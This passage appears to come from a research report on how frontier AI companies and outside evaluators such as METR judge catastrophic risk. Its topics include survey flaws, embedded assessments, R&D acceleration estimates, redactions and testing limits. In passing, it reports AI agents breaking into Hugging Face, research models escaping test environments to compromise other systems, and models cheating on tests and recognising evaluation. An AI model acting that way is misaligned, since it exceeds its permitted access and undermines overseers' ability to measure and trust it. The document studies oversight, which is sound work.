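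METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the risk report in which Anthropic relied on the February survey and thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a 2025 experiment, for example, METR found that experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them by 19%. Tools have improved since then, but the experiment shows how far people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

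METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its small survey as a no. The error hardly changes the percentage, but it matters more that Anthropic treated a missing answer as evidence that the model was safe.

Even a better survey might have measured the wrong thing. The survey asked about replacing a researcher, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do a researcher's whole job. If a model did 80% of everyone's work but needed help with the rest, all sixteen respondents would truthfully say that it could not replace a researcher.

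METR nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based its agreement partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's judgment was therefore probably right, but its published argument did not support it, a problem that a company would miss if it recorded only whether its decisions turned out well.

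Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also gave models' scores on a test of their ability to substitute for the company's researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. Such scores avoid some of the problems of a staff survey, but readers still need to know what score would mean a model could replace a researcher.

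### Assessors with inside access

Outside assessors have gradually moved from reading documents to working in company offices. When METR reviewed an Anthropic pilot risk report in 2025, it saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review were revised several times as a result. The final texts give each side's final position, but readers cannot tell from them who persuaded whom.

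*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for a newer arrangement in which independent evaluators get roughly the access an employee would have to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working on site. The paper describes two early examples. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 was much larger, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes its staffing.

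| Company and date | Assessors | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents | Small scope, one assessor |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, six days on site | How OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face | Assessors could not query the model involved or directly access infrastructure data |
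| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, for 11 weeks | Whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The March assessor, one outsider with three weeks, found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. The incident at OpenAI was so large that the assessors gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

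Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously. Assessors could attend meetings, read messaging channels and interview staff, as ethnographers do. One proposed task is to check whether staff review and escalate warnings from monitoring software, which would let assessors watch people decide what to do about a possible problem. But an assessor has to judge whether the company's handling was adequate, while a researcher studying judgment would also ask why an employee closed a particular warning and what a colleague thought of that decision.

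Assessors who depend on a company for access and money may also soften their findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on what they find. It also calls for frontier companies to own no part of the evaluators and do no other significant business with them. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

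Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluation groups share board members and funders, and that much of their money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long supported work on AI risks. One group's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These links do not show that any finding is wrong, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning more than once. The more likely problem is that assessors and company staff who have read the same arguments and worked for the same organisations will overlook the same things. These omissions would be hard to detect from their reports, because neither side would object to them.

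### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of judgment at a frontier company so far. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys and internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

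The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this highly uncertain.

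Anthropic had covered the same subject in its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic publicly reported a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

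Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and would not guess that the company considered a figure above two plausible. The tester with 500 prompts had a similarly narrow pass. At Anthropic, the people who wrote the private version knew how close the estimate was and said so. The public version omits this uncertainty, and no outsider has described who removed it or why. Whoever did may simply have wanted a shorter sentence.

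METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organisations had much of the same evidence but differed on whether it was enough to trigger a warning.

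The redactions make it hard for readers to take a side. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it said its redactions were meant to protect confidential details that could accelerate other developers. This reason is plausible, since competitors could copy a company's methods for speeding up research. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and state whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can read how the assessors resolved this ambiguity, but without the evidence they can't check that judgment by weighing it themselves.

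Companies do not always redact this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, because evidence about research speed is more useful to a competitor than much of the evidence about whether agents misbehave.

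### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

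When measurements are this imprecise, a threshold that includes expectations lets a company act on a forecast and prepare its safeguards earlier. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, a company that required proof of a factor of two might wait through several more models.

Outsiders with the data can recalculate a growth rate, but they can't check an expectation unless they know what the company expected, by when and how confidently. The company could state, for example, that it sees a 70% chance of at least a twofold acceleration by March. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with what happened and, after several forecasts, learn whether the company tends to expect changes too early or too late.

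Anthropic's wording also left its disagreement with METR unresolved, because the company accepted that the threshold now applied but not that its July models might already have crossed it. The timing suggests that METR may have changed Anthropic's mind. However, METR had been working in the company's offices since August, so the staff involved could have reached their view at any point in the autumn, with or without METR's help. A company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks early. A researcher would need to know what the decision-makers believed in September to tell these explanations apart, and that information is not in the filing.

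### What outside testers say about time and access

Most outside testers have never worked on site at a frontier company. They test a model through an online interface shortly before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers often cannot examine a model's internal workings, and they may have to trust the developer's description of its training.

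Testers described similar conditions in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face break-in. Some said their time with a model before release had shrunk, in some cases from weeks to days. They often shared a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit.

A limit of this kind affects what testers can conclude. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, and three teams share a connection that allows 300 tasks a day. If they split it equally, each team can run 500 tasks in five days, which gives it about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of seeing the failure at least once. To raise that chance to 95%, a team would need to run 3,000 tasks, which would take 30 days. If a team sees no failure in five days, it can truthfully report that it found nothing, and the developer can repeat this in a system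 card.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks. A contract red teamer in Ren and colleagues' study described similar pressure from his boss. Chan described an incentive but did not say that anyone had softened a finding. Testers who need a company's cooperation have good reason to be careful with reporters, so the article cannot show how often the incentive affects results.

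Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated, so testers must guess how a model would behave if it didn't think it was being tested. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

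Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that testing before public release now comes too late, because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing, supports his argument. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He adds that nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what had happened. NPR's Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also notes open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

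### Whether findings from elsewhere apply

Most of what researchers know about safety judgments comes from students who build public datasets, teams that build products on other companies' models, and red teamers in China. Frontier companies probably face some of the same difficulties, but others depend on circumstances those companies do not share.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' participants mostly sent single prompts and often inherited their definition of harm from a public dataset. Neither habit describes a frontier company well in late 2026. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour. The assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI covered agents that carry out long tasks. A company that writes its own safety policy also has less need to borrow a definition of harm. It may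 instead keep using its own old definition for the same reasons that students reuse a public one, such as to compare scores from year to year, but nobody has studied whether this happens.

By the companies' own account, their safety claims also depend on the choice of test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, and that good tests are hard to build. Like the benchmark comparisons that Hardy and colleagues studied, such a comparison does not establish whether the better model is safe enough.

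Frontier companies share some habits with product teams. OpenAI's staff ran vibe checks on the overly agreeable update, much as van der Maden and colleagues' participants did with their own products. The two are less alike in how they can fix problems. A product team that uses somebody else's model can change the prompt or the document search, while a frontier company can also retrain the model. The frontier company therefore has more ways to act on a bad result but also more possible causes to investigate, so the gap between a result and a remedy might be narrower or wider than the one product teams describe.

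The red teamers Ren and colleagues studied in China differ from safety staff at frontier companies more in the jobs they do than in the country they work in. Many were inexperienced and worked for clients or managers who could end an exercise at will. Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, go to an outside reviewer who can publish objections. The pressure to stop looking for problems may exist in both settings, but a manager at Anthropic would find it harder to hide a decision to stop from people who read the internal evidence.

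Some general reasons also suggest that frontier companies reach judgments in the same way as other organisations, while others suggest that they do so differently. These reasons are not all equally well supported.

| Reason | Suggests that practice is | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has settled how to measure the risk | Similar | Good: METR's criticism of the staff survey, and evidence at Anthropic with several plausible readings |
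| Deadlines cut testing short | Similar | Good for outside testers, but for company staff mainly one interviewee in 2024 |
| Testers rely on tacit skill | Similar | OpenAI's account of one update, and otherwise inference from other workplaces |
| Dedicated teams are larger | Different | Inference: such teams exist, but no study compares their decisions with those of smaller teams |
| Companies write thresholds in advance | Different | Good that thresholds exist, but mixed on how much they constrain a decision |
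| Outsiders review the reasoning | Different | Good for some of Anthropic's reports, and thinner for other companies |

Companies have specialised staff. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report from an industry body, describes a typical process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. A larger team can run more tests and divide the work among specialists. But it may also add steps between the person who sees an odd reply and the person who approves the release, and studies of other companies describe findings being lost between those two people. It is not known which effect is stronger, and we cannot tell from the number of staff.

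Written thresholds change what people disagree about, but they don't end the disagreement. At the gym chain, the engineers and managers could disagree about whether a result was serious at all. At Anthropic in August, everyone knew which threshold mattered, and the dispute was over whether the evidence had crossed it. That is progress, because METR could object to a specific judgment. But people still had to choose an indicator, decide how much to trust it, and decide how to describe a figure of 1.97.

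Outside review has had the most visible effect. After METR objected to the February risk report, it wrote a second review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections and said it expected the company to update the public version to match. Few practitioners in other studies had a reviewer who could send their work back. The effect may not extend to companies that give reviewers less access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

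The agreements that companies are now negotiating could settle some of these questions. AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let embedded evaluators describe how their conclusions differ from those of employees. An evaluator could ask each member of a safety team for a private written judgment before a release meeting and later publish how many had disagreed with the outcome, which no system card has reported. The evaluator could publish this count without naming anyone or revealing how the model works, so a company would have little reason to redact it for security reasons.
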